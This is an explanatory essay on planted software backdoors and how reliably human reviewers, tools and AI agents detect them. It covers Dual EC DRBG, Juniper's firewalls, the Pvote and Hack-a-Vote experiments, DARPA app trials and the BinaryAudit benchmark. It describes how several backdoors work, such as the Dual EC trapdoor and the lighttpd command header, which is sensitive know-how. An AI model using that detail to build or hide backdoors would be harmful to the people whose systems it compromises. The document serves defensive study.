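In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. In Dual EC, anyone who has such a private key can use it to calculate d. Johnson added that Q could have been generated by a public method instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

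By January 2005, two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the attack and applied for a patent on both using and preventing it. Members of the standards committee also learned of the problem, but Kelsey recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, slides from December 2013, that it "didn't seem like a real threat" to them. At least one company had already built a product with the original points, so the committee kept them and added an option for generating others.

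In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson wrote that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a backdoor, and that they did not know whether the designer knew d. The security expert Schneier was blunter in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, writing that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. That was a poor reason to keep it, because someone who had the numbers would not have left any evidence in the standard or the products.

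In September 2013, the New York Times, reporting on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, said that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. RSA Security had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE. According to Reuters' *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020), the company had accepted a $10 million contract to include the algorithm. RSA said it would not have knowingly installed a backdoor.

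NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. It removed the algorithm from a draft of the standard in April 2014 (NIST, 2014) and from the final version in June 2015. The review that followed, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (2014), concluded that NIST needed enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) acknowledged that NIST had lacked knowledge of elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it.

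### What is proved about intent

The mathematics proves that d exists and that anyone who knows it can predict the generator's output. Kelsey has confirmed that P and Q came from the NSA, so the NSA could have known d. It is an inference that the NSA kept d and designed the algorithm to make this prediction possible. Nobody has published d, and the NSA has not admitted to having it.

Much evidence supports the inference, including the leaked memos as newspapers described them, the payment to RSA and Johnson's email. A change to the standard in March 2007 is more ambiguous. The 2006 version let programs mix additional input, such as the current time, into the state before each request. This broke the link between a short output and the next state, so knowing d often no longer helped. The new version updated the state once more at the end of each request, which restored the link. The official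 purpose was to protect a number already produced if someone later stole the state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that the NSA noticed its backdoor had stopped working and persuaded NIST to repair it, but describes this only as a "current theory".

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself, expected nobody else to want something so slow, and had no objection to other people choosing other points. This explains why the algorithm was in the standard, but not why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a public method, or why it paid RSA to use something it expected others to avoid. George also said that no one had shown the attack working in real life with their own points, although Bernstein and colleagues had published their TLS attacks the month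 before.

NIST acted without proof of intent, telling Bloomberg that it "no longer had full trust in the base assumptions" behind the algorithm's security. A certifier can sensibly act on lost trust alone, since nobody outside the NSA could have established what the agency knew.

### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which also encrypted traffic between sites such as two offices of a company. In October 2008, Juniper added Dual EC to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, using its own Q instead of the NSA's. It also meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, so that nobody outside would see the raw numbers.

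The second generator, X9.31, never ran. Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues reconstructed the history in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the software. A loop was supposed to run X9.31 until a counter passed 31, but another routine used the same counter and had already set it to 32, so the program skipped the loop and returned the raw output of Dual EC. In the same release, the random numbers that the firewall sent unencrypted grew from 20 to 32 bytes. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to recover Dual EC's state. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS with X9.31 did not notice that X9.31 never ran, and several experienced researchers who expected to find a bug in that code also missed it at first.

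In 2012, someone with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with another point and changed the expected answer in the self-test to match. This change alone let anyone who knew d for the new Q decrypt connections. The output looked as random as before, so no test of a firewall could have revealed the change. The following year, Juniper assured customers that its products were safe partly because it used points it had generated itself, but it was shipping products with the intruder's point.

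Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code, which also included a hidden password that gave administrator access. Its first repair restored the original Q. Juniper could identify the new Q as an intruder's because it had a record of the original, but there was nothing similar to check the original against. Juniper has never explained how it generated that point, and Checkoway and colleagues write that they have no way of knowing whether anyone knew its d. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered their findings.

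The researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted connections using only each connection's own traffic. This proves that the attack was practical, but not that the intruder used it. No victims other than Juniper had come to light by September 2021, when Bloomberg published *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers and U.S. Role* (2021).

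Accounts of who was responsible depend mostly on unnamed sources. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that it believed a national government was behind the change. According to Bloomberg, two people involved in the investigation and an internal document attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China rejects such accusations. Juniper told a researcher in 2016 that it used Dual EC because of a "customer requirement", according to a message seen by Reuters. Three Juniper employees and a former intelligence official told Bloomberg that the customer was the US Department of Defense, which made Dual EC a condition of some contracts.

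### Generating Q in public

Examining Q cannot show that nobody knows d, but a record of how someone made Q can. The designer chooses a starting value, called a seed, and puts it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. This number becomes the x-coordinate of Q:

seed → hash(seed) → Q.

If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, the designer tries another seed. Publishing the final seed allows anyone to repeat the calculation.

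To cheat, a designer would need to know an e such that Q = eP. If the designer chose e first and computed Q from it, they would then have to find a seed whose hash equals Q's x-coordinate, which is infeasible. If they instead generated Q from a seed, Q would pass the check, but finding e would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. A valid seed is therefore good evidence that nobody, including the designer, knows d. This claim of absence depends only on those two mathematical problems being hard.

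P must also be verifiable or fixed in advance, because a designer who generated Q honestly could still pick any d and publish P = dQ. Certicom's patent application already noted this requirement.

NIST's 2007 text included a procedure of this kind for companies that wanted their own points, and required their software to recompute the points from the seeds during its self-test. This check would have made the Juniper intruder's work harder, because the intruder would not have known the d for a Q generated from a new seed. To install a Q with a known d, the intruder would have had to disable the check, which is more conspicuous in a code review than a changed number. But the standard advised companies against using their own points and ruled those points out for certification. Kelsey said in 2015 that the procedure seemed never to have been used.

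### How much freedom a seed leaves

The main objection to this remedy is that the designer still chooses the seed, which NIST calls "an arbitrary value", and can try seeds until the result has a desired property. Getting a number whose first six hexadecimal digits are BADA55, for instance, takes about 16^6, or 17 million, attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016) presents the BADA55 Crypto project, which includes an ironic white paper on how to manipulate curve standards.

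Trying many seeds would not help someone who wants to know d. Suppose a designer lists 2^60 points with known multiples, then tries 2^60 seeds, hoping one leads to a listed point. That gives 2^120 chances of a match among roughly 2^255 possible x-coordinates, so the probability of success is about 1 in 2^135. The objection is much more serious for weaknesses that many candidates share. If one elliptic curve in a million had a flaw that only the designer knew about, the designer could probably find such a curve by trying a million seeds and then present it as random. Kelsey points out that there are no known attacks of cryptographic significance on NIST's curves when people use them as its standards describe, but the worry is about an unpublished attack.

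A designer can instead use a seed that seems to leave no choice, such as the first digits of π, but still has to decide which constant to use, how many digits to take, how to write them as bits and which hash function to apply. Six such decisions with ten reasonable options each allow a million different procedures, and any of them can look natural afterwards. It would be safer to publish the whole procedure first and then take the seed from a later event that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw, although people would still have to trust the draw.

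Dropping more bits of each Dual EC output would also have made d useless to anyone who knew it. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping about half the bits instead of 16, so that someone who knew d would have to guess about 128 missing bits, which is infeasible. In 2006, before the standard came out, cryptographers gave NIST another reason to drop more bits when they found that the outputs were slightly biased, but NIST left the number unchanged.

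## Expert reviewers and the bugs planted in Pvote

Several experienced researchers examined the code for Juniper's second random number generator, expecting a bug, and at first missed the one that kept the generator from running. Planting bugs in a program and asking good reviewers to find them can measure how often they miss a flaw. Ka-Ping Yee did this with a voting program called Pvote for a 2007 dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley.

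### The review and the modified copy

Pvote presents the ballot on a voting machine and takes the voter's choices. Yee wrote it in only 460 lines of Python so that people could realistically check all of it. Security experts reviewed the program and found no bugs. Yee then planted bugs in a copy and asked reviewers to find them.

Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints a description of this test by David Wagner, one of Yee's advisers, who was inviting other people to try it. Yee and Wagner told the reviewers that a 100-line region of one file contained at least one bug. The reviewers also received an outline of Pvote's design principles and the assurance document Yee and Wagner had written for the original program, a detailed argument that it is secure and free of bugs.

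The experiment simulated an attack by an insider, such as a programmer at the voting machine company, so Yee warned the reviewers to treat Pvote's authors as adversaries who might lie. Reviewers could still ask them questions. To save time, the authors promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could have checked mechanically or in an independent source, such as a question about the Python language or what the program does when it runs. A reviewer could therefore trust an answer about where the program uses a certain variable, but not an assurance that an odd line was harmless. Users of xz had no such warning when Jia Tan explained away the errors caused by the backdoor.

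Wagner writes that he and Yee deliberately chose a bug that would survive Logic & Accuracy Testing, a common check before elections. Officials cast some ballots, usually with at least one vote for each candidate, and compare the machine's totals with what they entered. The test covers very little of what voters may do. On a ballot with ten races and four candidates in each, four test ballots are enough to give every candidate a vote, but there are 4^10, or about a million, ways to vote in all ten races. Voters can also change their minds, go back or start again, and a bug may depend on the order of these actions.

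### What "no bugs found" was worth

In *how reliably do audits spot backdoors?*, Frantz (2013) wrote on a cryptography mailing list that he knew some of the reviewers and that they were very good at finding obscure bugs. He called the small number they found "quite scary".

Frantz's post gives no detection rate, but one can calculate how much the clean review of the original should lower the estimated chance of a bug at different rates. If reviewers find a certain kind of bug with probability d and never raise a false alarm, a clean review multiplies the odds that the program has such a bug by 1 − d. Suppose someone thought before the review that Pvote had a 20% chance of containing such a bug. The clean review lowers this to about 2% if d is 90%, to 11% if d is 50%, and only to 18% if d is 10%. The reviewers' report would be the same in all three cases. Their reputation suggests that d is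 high, and without the planted bugs there would have been little reason to doubt it.

The planted bugs were also easier to find in two respects than an unknown bug in the original. The reviewers had to search only 100 lines, and they knew there was something to find. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) offers some evidence about the second advantage. In this online experiment, developers reviewed a change to a program that contained a common vulnerability, without knowing that this was the point of the exercise. The researchers then asked anyone who did not think they had found the vulnerability to look again, and a significant number of those who had missed it found it once they knew it was there. The warning probably matters less for security experts, who are looking for flaws anyway, but a reviewer who has found nothing after several hours has more reason to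 continue if they know there is a bug.

On the other hand, time was short, and Frantz said this was why Yee confined the bugs to 100 lines. Frantz was replying to Bill Cox, who thought that bugs in so small a region would not have survived a year of open-source review. That may be true if many people read those lines, but public code often gets much less attention, as the 18-year-old flaw in EDK II's networking code illustrates.

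The experiment also had too few reviewers and bugs to give a precise detection rate. If reviewers found two of four planted bugs, for example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that experts can miss bugs in a short, clear program than for any particular value of d. The clean review still gives some reason to trust Pvote, but most of the reason comes from its small size and from the assurance argument, which reviewers can check step by step.

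Pvote was also an unusually difficult place to hide anything. Wagner stresses that he and Yee designed it to be secure and added the flaw only afterwards. An author who planned a backdoor from the start could arrange the whole program around it, and programmers have held competitions to write malicious code that looks harmless. Frantz adds that a backdoor can depend on several innocent-looking pieces in different parts of a program, so the difficulty of the search grows faster than the program's length. If a backdoor consists of two lines that are harmless separately, a reviewer has 4,950 pairs to consider in 100 lines and 105,570 in 460 lines, which is 21 times as many pairs in 4.6 times as much code. Reviewers don't check every pair, and a good one can dismiss most combinations at once, but this is harder if the author has made the relevant parts look unrelated.

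### Hack-a-Vote

Students at Rice University did a similar exercise with Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting program of about 2,000 lines of Java, in a security course taught by Dan Wallach. In 2003, students worked in pairs. Each pair spent two weeks playing corrupt developers who wanted to rig an election without being caught, then had a week to examine the altered programs of two other pairs. The students knew the original program, but the university's honor code forbade them to compare the altered code with it. A comparison would have shown every changed line immediately, and a real examiner might have no clean version to compare with.

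Several pairs designed their changes to escape testing. One program moved votes to a favoured party only on terminals numbered above two, because the pair behind it expected testers to use no more than two. Another started cheating only after a certain number of ballots. It recognised the favoured candidate by a number calculated from the name, so a reviewer would not see the name in the code.

Other changes let people vote without authorisation. Voters had to enter a four-digit PIN from an election official, and some pairs made the program accept numbers already in the code for other reasons, such as 10, the number of PINs active at one time. A subtler change weakened the PIN generator by starting it from the number of seconds past the hour, which left only 3,600 possible starting values. Two four-digit PINs can form 100 million combinations, so a voter who knew two PINs issued close together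 could try all the starting values, find the one that produced both, and calculate further valid PINs. As with Dual EC, the individual numbers would have looked normal.

Two pairs examined each program. Both found the planted change in about two-thirds of cases, and at least one found it in all cases but one. If exactly one pair found it in nearly all of the remaining third, a single pair's average detection rate was about 83%. A clean report from one pair would then cut the odds of a change like these to about a sixth. A second clean report would add less than the first, since both pairs probably tended to miss the same changes. The change that both pairs missed was a command-line option, a setting chosen when starting the program, which disrupted communication between the voting terminal and the officials' console.

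One pair of developers altered how the program decides whether two candidates are the same. If one candidate's name was the beginning of another's, one of them received both candidates' votes and the other disappeared from the results. Some student reviewers noticed the altered code but did not work out this consequence, though a mistake in the change may have made it harder to understand. In a real inspection, they might have reported a minor programming error and let the maker explain it.

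These rates are hard to transfer to real voting machines. The students had other courses, so full-time examiners might do better. But the students also knew the original program, which was short and well commented, and the rules did not allow drastic changes to it. The software in a Diebold voting machine used at the time had more than 50,000 lines. An employee of a company that had independently reviewed it guessed that malicious code in a program of that size would have a 99.9% chance of escaping detection.

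Wallach was still running the exercise five years later. *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a Rice University announcement, quotes him saying that students "often, but not always" found the changes. He saw little reason to believe that official certification of voting machines would catch the kind of changes his students made.

Adding reviewers does not guarantee a complete search. In another experiment, 30 paid developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of common types, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer's detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

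### Malicious apps made to order

DARPA paid for a much larger series of experiments between 2012 and 2015 to help analysts keep malicious phone apps out of a store for the US military. Five Directions, the company that ran the experiments, describes them in *Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity* (2016). Specialist teams wrote Android apps with hidden malicious functions and mixed in some harmless ones. University and company teams then examined these apps with tools they were developing, while a control team used existing tools and methods.

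The apps were considerably longer than Pvote. Fraser (2015), in *Demonstrating the Absence of Malice in Commodity Software*, gives two examples from the programme, which he managed. One, an app of 15,000 lines, recorded and replayed the dialling tones for joining conference calls. It secretly added tones that called the attacker first, so the attacker could sit in the middle of the call. The other, a game of 10,000 lines, normally searched the local network for other players for 30 seconds. When triggered, it searched for eight hours, long enough for the user to carry the phone into a protected network. Its developers had split the malicious function into 30 to 40 pieces and spread them through the code.

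In one experiment in spring 2014, the control team made a single correct detection and scored 10%. In the next take-home experiment, which the teams did in their own laboratories, it analysed only seven of 14 malicious apps and again detected one. A clean verdict from analysts with a detection rate of 10% would reduce the odds of a hidden function by only a tenth.

The way the organisers scored findings may partly explain this poor result. In an earlier experiment, analysts had found many unintended problems, from simple bugs to real security flaws, so the organisers set up a question-and-answer system to keep them searching for the planted function. The control team did not use it in the experiment where it scored 10%, so it may have spent time on accidental flaws. Certifiers face this difficulty too, because an analyst who finds a serious bug in a real app may reasonably think the work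 is done, and there is nobody to say that the deliberate function is somewhere else.

Analysts with the new tools did much better when they had time. The MIT and University of Utah teams scored 90% in the experiment where the control team scored 10%, and three teams correctly analysed every malicious app in each of the last two take-home experiments. Results varied more under a fixed time limit. In spring 2014, five teams got at most one of four apps right, usually the harmless one. In the final timed experiment, two teams found the malicious function in every app, and Utah found it in half of them.

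These successes are impressive because the apps' authors had copies of the research tools and could test their work against them. Fraser argues that an attacker who submits an app to a real store is worse off, because the attacker doesn't know which analyses it must evade. But the analysts also had help they would not have in practice. They could consult the question-and-answer system, and by the end they had faced several rounds of apps written for the same programme.

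*Sound and Precise Malware Analysis for Android via Pushdown Reachability* (2013) shows the effect of the tools most clearly, because the same five students judged 52 of the programme's apps with two versions of an analysis tool. The researchers shuffled the apps so that no student saw the same one twice. One version tracked more precisely which part of a program can run after which. Students were more accurate and faster with that version, and both differences were statistically significant. The value of a human review therefore depends on the tools as well as the reviewers, and a detection rate measured with one set of tools may not apply to another.

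By 2015, according to Fraser, analysts with the new tools could examine about one app a day with an accuracy of at least 80%. If that were also their detection rate, a clean verdict would cut the odds of a hidden function like those in the experiments to about a fifth of what they were before. For a follow-up programme on the built-in software of devices, Fraser proposed that analysts list broad classes of malicious behaviour and rule out each one. This makes a claim of absence more precise because it names what the analysts excluded, but someone still has to write the list. Fraser concedes that "I have thought of all the possible malicious scenarios" is difficult to say with confidence.

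## AI agents and the backdoors planted in BinaryAudit

DARPA's analysts could examine about one phone app a day. By early 2026, AI agents could attempt the same kind of inspection on their own, taking between a few minutes and two hours. BinaryAudit, a benchmark that the company Quesma published in February 2026, measures how often the agents succeed.

To build BinaryAudit, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*) took four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the remote-login server Dropbear, the traffic distributor Sozu, and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to devices on a network. They added backdoors by hand, compiled the programs and gave the agents only the resulting binaries. Compiling discards most of the names and structure that make source code readable. A decompiler can turn machine code back into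 something like C, but its output is full of invented names such as FUN_00130550. The agents could use two free decompilers, Radare2 and the NSA's Ghidra.

In most tasks, the agent must give the backdoored function's start address, so guessing that a backdoor exists is not enough to pass. In a few others, the agent gets three binaries and must identify which contain a backdoor. Eight tasks use clean binaries, for which the correct answer is that there is no backdoor. Six more test only whether an agent can operate the tools. The leading models passed all six, so difficulty using the tools does not explain the backdoors they missed.

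The complete task list, Harbor's *binary-audit*, has 46 entries, but the published results cover 33. The omitted tasks include all six on Caddy, a web server written in Go. Ghidra needed 40 minutes to load Caddy and still misread it, while IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler, took five minutes and produced usable code. The published rates therefore apply only to programs that the free tools can read.

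### The right function, judged harmless

In the web server lighttpd, the researchers hid a function that looks for an undocumented line, "X-Forwarded-Debug", in a visitor's request, runs its contents as a command, and sends back the result. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes. The model first searched the server and its 26 libraries for suspicious text, such as the names of command shells, and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each library imports. One library used popen, which runs commands. The model traced popen to the function that called it, decompiled that function, and confirmed that the server used it.

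The library still contained the function's name, li_check_debug_header, although BinaryAudit's binaries are supposed to lack such names. The model's output described a "debug header" function calling popen as a classic backdoor pattern, but an adversary would have chosen a less suspicious name.

The backdoor in dnsmasq was just as crude. Devices that join a network exchange numbered options with the server, and the researchers added seven lines that run the contents of option 224 as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the text "/bin/sh", the usual command shell, and traced it to the right function and the call that starts the shell. It then concluded that this was probably the legitimate feature with which dnsmasq runs a script when it assigns an address. It never checked whether the command came from the server's owner, as in the legitimate feature, or could come from anyone on the network,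 as in the backdoor.

The model found the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the program was allowed to perform it. A search for dangerous operations would have counted this as a success. The failure was also inconsistent, since Opus 4.6 solved the basic dnsmasq task in two of three runs.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It reported that a server with no backdoor ran the value of its max-cache-ttl setting as a command. The source code reads that value as a number and never runs it. A rule like Mozilla's, which accepts only reports with a working test case, would have removed this false alarm.

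### Results by program

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest detection rate, 49%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also flagged 17% of clean binaries. GPT-5.2-Codex, run at its highest reasoning setting, detected 46% of the backdoors and flagged no clean binaries. Across all the models in the February write-up, 28% of the answers on clean binaries were false alarms.

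Two other Quesma pages, *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* and *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh*, give the results for each task. Each task was run three times, so the results can be converted into the following counts. One of Opus 4.6's 99 runs is missing, which makes little difference.

| Program | Runs with a backdoor | Found by Opus 4.6 | Found by GPT-5.2-Codex | Clean runs | Flagged by Opus 4.6 | Flagged by GPT-5.2-Codex |
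|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnsmasq | 24 | 15 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropbear | 9 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| lighttpd | 15 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sozu | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 6 | 0 |

The averages hide large differences. GPT-5.2-Codex found most of the backdoors in dnsmasq and none in Dropbear. Opus 4.6 found some in Dropbear, but it also flagged the clean version in five of six runs, so its alarms about Dropbear are weak evidence until someone checks them. A buyer would have learned little about Dropbear from either model.

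One of the Dropbear backdoors makes the server accept any password. According to Quesma's *Dropbear Broken Authentication Detection*, the best models found it in two of three runs, and Opus 4.6 averaged 89 minutes and $7.62 per attempt. Starting the server and typing a wrong password would have revealed it in seconds. In a subtler version, the code that handles a failed login contains a single assignment that marks the login as complete. Every model listed in Quesma's *dropbear brokenauth2 detect* scored 0%, as did Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex in their own tables.

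Opus 4.6 apparently never started the task with lighttpd binaries for several types of processor, since its runs cost nothing and lasted less than a minute. At least one of the zeros therefore doesn't reflect how well it reads code. Without that task, its detection rate would be about 52%.

Grabowski and colleagues write that their backdoors "weren't particularly sophisticated" and that a skilled person could spot them relatively easily. They did not measure how well people do, and the Pvote experiment makes the claim about skilled people hard to take for granted. But they clearly made no serious attempt to hide the backdoors. Five of the scored tasks are labelled "obfuscated", and three of these have a plain version with the same dnsmasq backdoor. GPT-5.2-Codex found the backdoor in all nine runs on the plain versions and in six of nine on the obfuscated ones. Opus 4.6 found it in five of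 nine runs on each. These runs are too few to show how much mild disguise helps, and no task in the benchmark tests the kind of disguise used for xz.

### Newer models on a different test

In November 2026, the newest models in Quesma's table were still GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were several generations behind. The nearest evidence on later models comes from SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions from its binary. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the benchmark's 262 binaries, which were built from private programs that no model can have seen in training. The programs average about 17,000 lines, and the researchers protected them with 44 techniques of their own that make analysis harder.

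OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Given how well Astra reads binaries, it would probably have followed the dnsmasq command back to the network packet, and it would be less likely to invent code that isn't there, so it should do much better on BinaryAudit than the models in the table.

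The 99.2% does not apply as easily to unknown binaries. Each SRE-Bench binary comes with six questions that have definite answers, and Vals AI, which also runs the benchmark, describes a server that grades the responses automatically. Four attempts are useful if there is a way to tell which one is right. When an agent inspects an unknown binary four times and reports a backdoor once, there is no such grader to show which result is correct.

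### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability p that a program has a backdoor, and a tool with detection rate d and false positive rate f reports nothing. By Bayes' rule, the remaining probability is

P(backdoor | clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

For p = 10% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.051 and the other term in the denominator is 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.747, so the result is 0.051/0.798, or about 6.4%. That drop from 10% gives a buyer who was worried enough to commission the search little reason to stop worrying.

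| Detection rate | False positive rate | Suspicion after a clean report, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 49% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17% | 6.4% |
| 46% (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 0% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 99.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

False alarms make a clean report weaker evidence because clean programs then receive fewer clean reports. GPT-5.2-Codex raises fewer false alarms than Gemini, so its clean report is slightly stronger evidence despite its lower detection rate. The calculation also treats every failed run as a clean report, although in some of those runs the agent may have flagged an innocent function in a backdoored program. If agents did this as often as they flagged functions in clean binaries, the 6.4% would fall to about 5.4%.

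A clean report from a tool with no false alarms lowers the estimated probability of a backdoor from 10% to 0.1% only if the tool detects about 99.1% of backdoors. If GPT-6 Astra's 88% on SRE-Bench somehow held for backdoors, again with no false alarms, a clean report would lower 10% to 1.3%. If the initial estimate is 1%, a detection rate of about 90% is enough to reach 0.1%, but much of the reassurance then comes from the low initial estimate, which doesn't come from the search.

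BinaryAudit is too small to show a detection rate of 99.1%. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would require a tool to find more than 300 different planted backdoors without a miss, and the published results cover 19. The evidence on false alarms is just as limited, since GPT-5.2-Codex's 0% rate rests on 24 runs over eight clean tasks. Even if all the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 12%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because nearly all software is clean. Confirming that would take about 300,000 runs on clean software without a false alarm, or roughly $400,000 at GPT-5.2-Codex's average cost.

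Repeating the search helps less than it would if the runs were independent. In three runs, Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 19 backdoors (68%) at least once and missed the other six every time. Three independent runs would find a given backdoor with probability 1 − 0.51³, or 87%. Opus 4.6 also raised at least one false alarm on three of the eight clean tasks. Three clean reports from it would lower a 10% suspicion of a backdoor to about 5.3%, compared with 7.0% for one report. Adding GPT-5.2-Codex raises the number of backdoors found at least once from 13 to 14.

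All of these figures are for an average backdoor from the benchmark. An adversary would build something closer to the five that both models missed in every run, and for those a clean report leaves the 10% suspicion unchanged. It costs an adversary little to find out which designs escape detection, since even Opus 4.6's most expensive task averaged $14 a run. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adapt their code to publicly available models in this way, and suggest that defenders will need private models.

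Even when a tool is mediocre, its alarms are more useful than its clean reports, which give a person nothing to check. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 10%, an alarm from Gemini 3.1 Pro raises it only to about 24%. But the alarm includes an address, so a person can inspect the function there and determine whether it contains a backdoor.

### A checklist from 2007

Claude Opus 4.5 found the lighttpd backdoor with commands that are much older than language models. In *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, Wysopal and Eng (2007) recommended searching a binary for the string "/bin/sh", which they called "easy but surprisingly effective". They also suggested listing the functions a program imports and tracing any odd ones to the code that calls them.

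Their method sorts backdoors into classes and gives signs of each that a tool can look for without running the program. To find secret passwords, it collects all fixed text in the program and keeps what the program compares with an input. This would catch the backdoor in the database InterBase, which for more than seven years accepted the user name "politically" with the password "correct". To find time bombs, it looks at what the program does after reading the clock, and to find unwanted network traffic, it lists outgoing connections to fixed addresses. Another class covers changes to variables that control security, such as a user's privileges. The Dropbear backdoor that every listed model missed belongs to this class, and an analyst with the source code could find it by checking every line that marks a login as complete.

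Such signs only justify a closer look, because harmless programs have them too. Wysopal and Eng consider it "impossible to programmatically determine the intent of application logic", and two of their examples show why.

In 2003, someone secretly added a change to a copy of the Linux kernel's source code. It contained "current->uid = 0", which sets the user's number to 0, the administrator's number, instead of comparing the two as a double equals sign would. This makes the user the administrator. In 2006, the graphics server X.Org had a check for administrator rights that used "geteuid" instead of "geteuid()". Without the parentheses, the expression refers to the function's location in memory, which is never 0, so the condition was always true and ordinary users could load their own modules.

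Each flaw consists of only a character or two and gives a local user privileges they should not have. Wysopal and Eng call the first an attempted backdoor and the second probably a mistake, with "no way to be certain". The Linux change stood out because someone had altered the source archive directly, and a tool that examines only the code has no access to that kind of evidence.

### Comparing behaviour in ROSA

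The fuzzing tool ROSA avoids the question of intent by comparing the system calls a program makes on each new input with those it makes on a similar, presumably normal input. To measure similarity, ROSA records which steps the program takes between blocks of code on each input. If a new input differs from stored input A in two steps and from stored input B in three, ROSA compares it with A and checks whether the program made the same types of system call on both.

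When ROSA detected a backdoor, it took an hour and a half on average. Its detection rate of 87% can't be compared directly with BinaryAudit's 49%, because the backdoors were different and ROSA runs the program while the agents mostly read it. Stringer, an older tool, is a fairer comparison because it was tested on the same 17 backdoors as ROSA. It searches binaries for fixed text that looks like part of a trigger, much as Wysopal and Eng proposed. It detected four of the backdoors and left an analyst an average of 308 pieces of text to examine. Kokkonis and colleagues report that ROSA left about seven inputs, which took roughly two minutes each to examine.

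The method depends on those 15 minutes of human work. In the ten runs on the Belkin router in which ROSA never triggered the backdoor, it still reported between two and six suspicious inputs, and a person had to recognise all of them as harmless before the result counted as clean. Some inputs are easy to judge, such as one containing the command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ" that made the file-transfer server ProFTPD open a command line with administrator rights. Kokkonis and colleagues write that judging such reports requires understanding what the program should do, and that no fully automatic solution exists.

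The method also assumes that triggers are rare. If the fuzzer hits the trigger during the first minute, while ROSA is still collecting normal inputs, ROSA can record the backdoor's behaviour as normal. This happened in about 6% of runs but never prevented detection, because the collection also held inputs that showed the proper behaviour. The Dropbear server that accepts any password would be harder to detect, because almost every login attempt would succeed from the start and ROSA would probably record those successes as normal.

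### A Trojan in a chip design

Similar tools exist for hardware, where engineers call a malicious circuit a Trojan. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI assistant that answers questions about hardware security and can run checks on a design. The paper demonstrates it on an S-Box, a part of the AES encryption standard that replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table. After three particular bytes arrive in a row, the Trojan in this S-Box leaks a secret key, one bit at a time, through a status light's signal.

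VeriChat first checked the design for syntax errors and found none. It then translated the design into a list of components, which included seven one-bit memory cells that a plain S-Box does not need. Next, it wrote a test that sent ordinary bytes, a near match for the trigger, and then the trigger itself, and in the simulation the key appeared on the status light. Last, it used a formal tool to check the rule that the light must stay off after the trigger, and the tool found a violation.

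The simulation demonstrates the leak, but the formal result is less convincing than it looks. The tool reported the violation at step 1, before three bytes could have arrived one after another, so it had probably started from an impossible state in which the leak was already under way. The case was also easy, because VeriChat had the readable design, in which one of the extra memory cells was called "trojan_armed". Random simulation would also be feasible for such a small circuit, since it would take about 17 million random bytes on average to hit the trigger.

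The demonstration used one Trojan and no clean designs, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. Saha and colleagues' figure of 87.73% is the share of factual claims that were correct in VeriChat's written answers to 40 questions.

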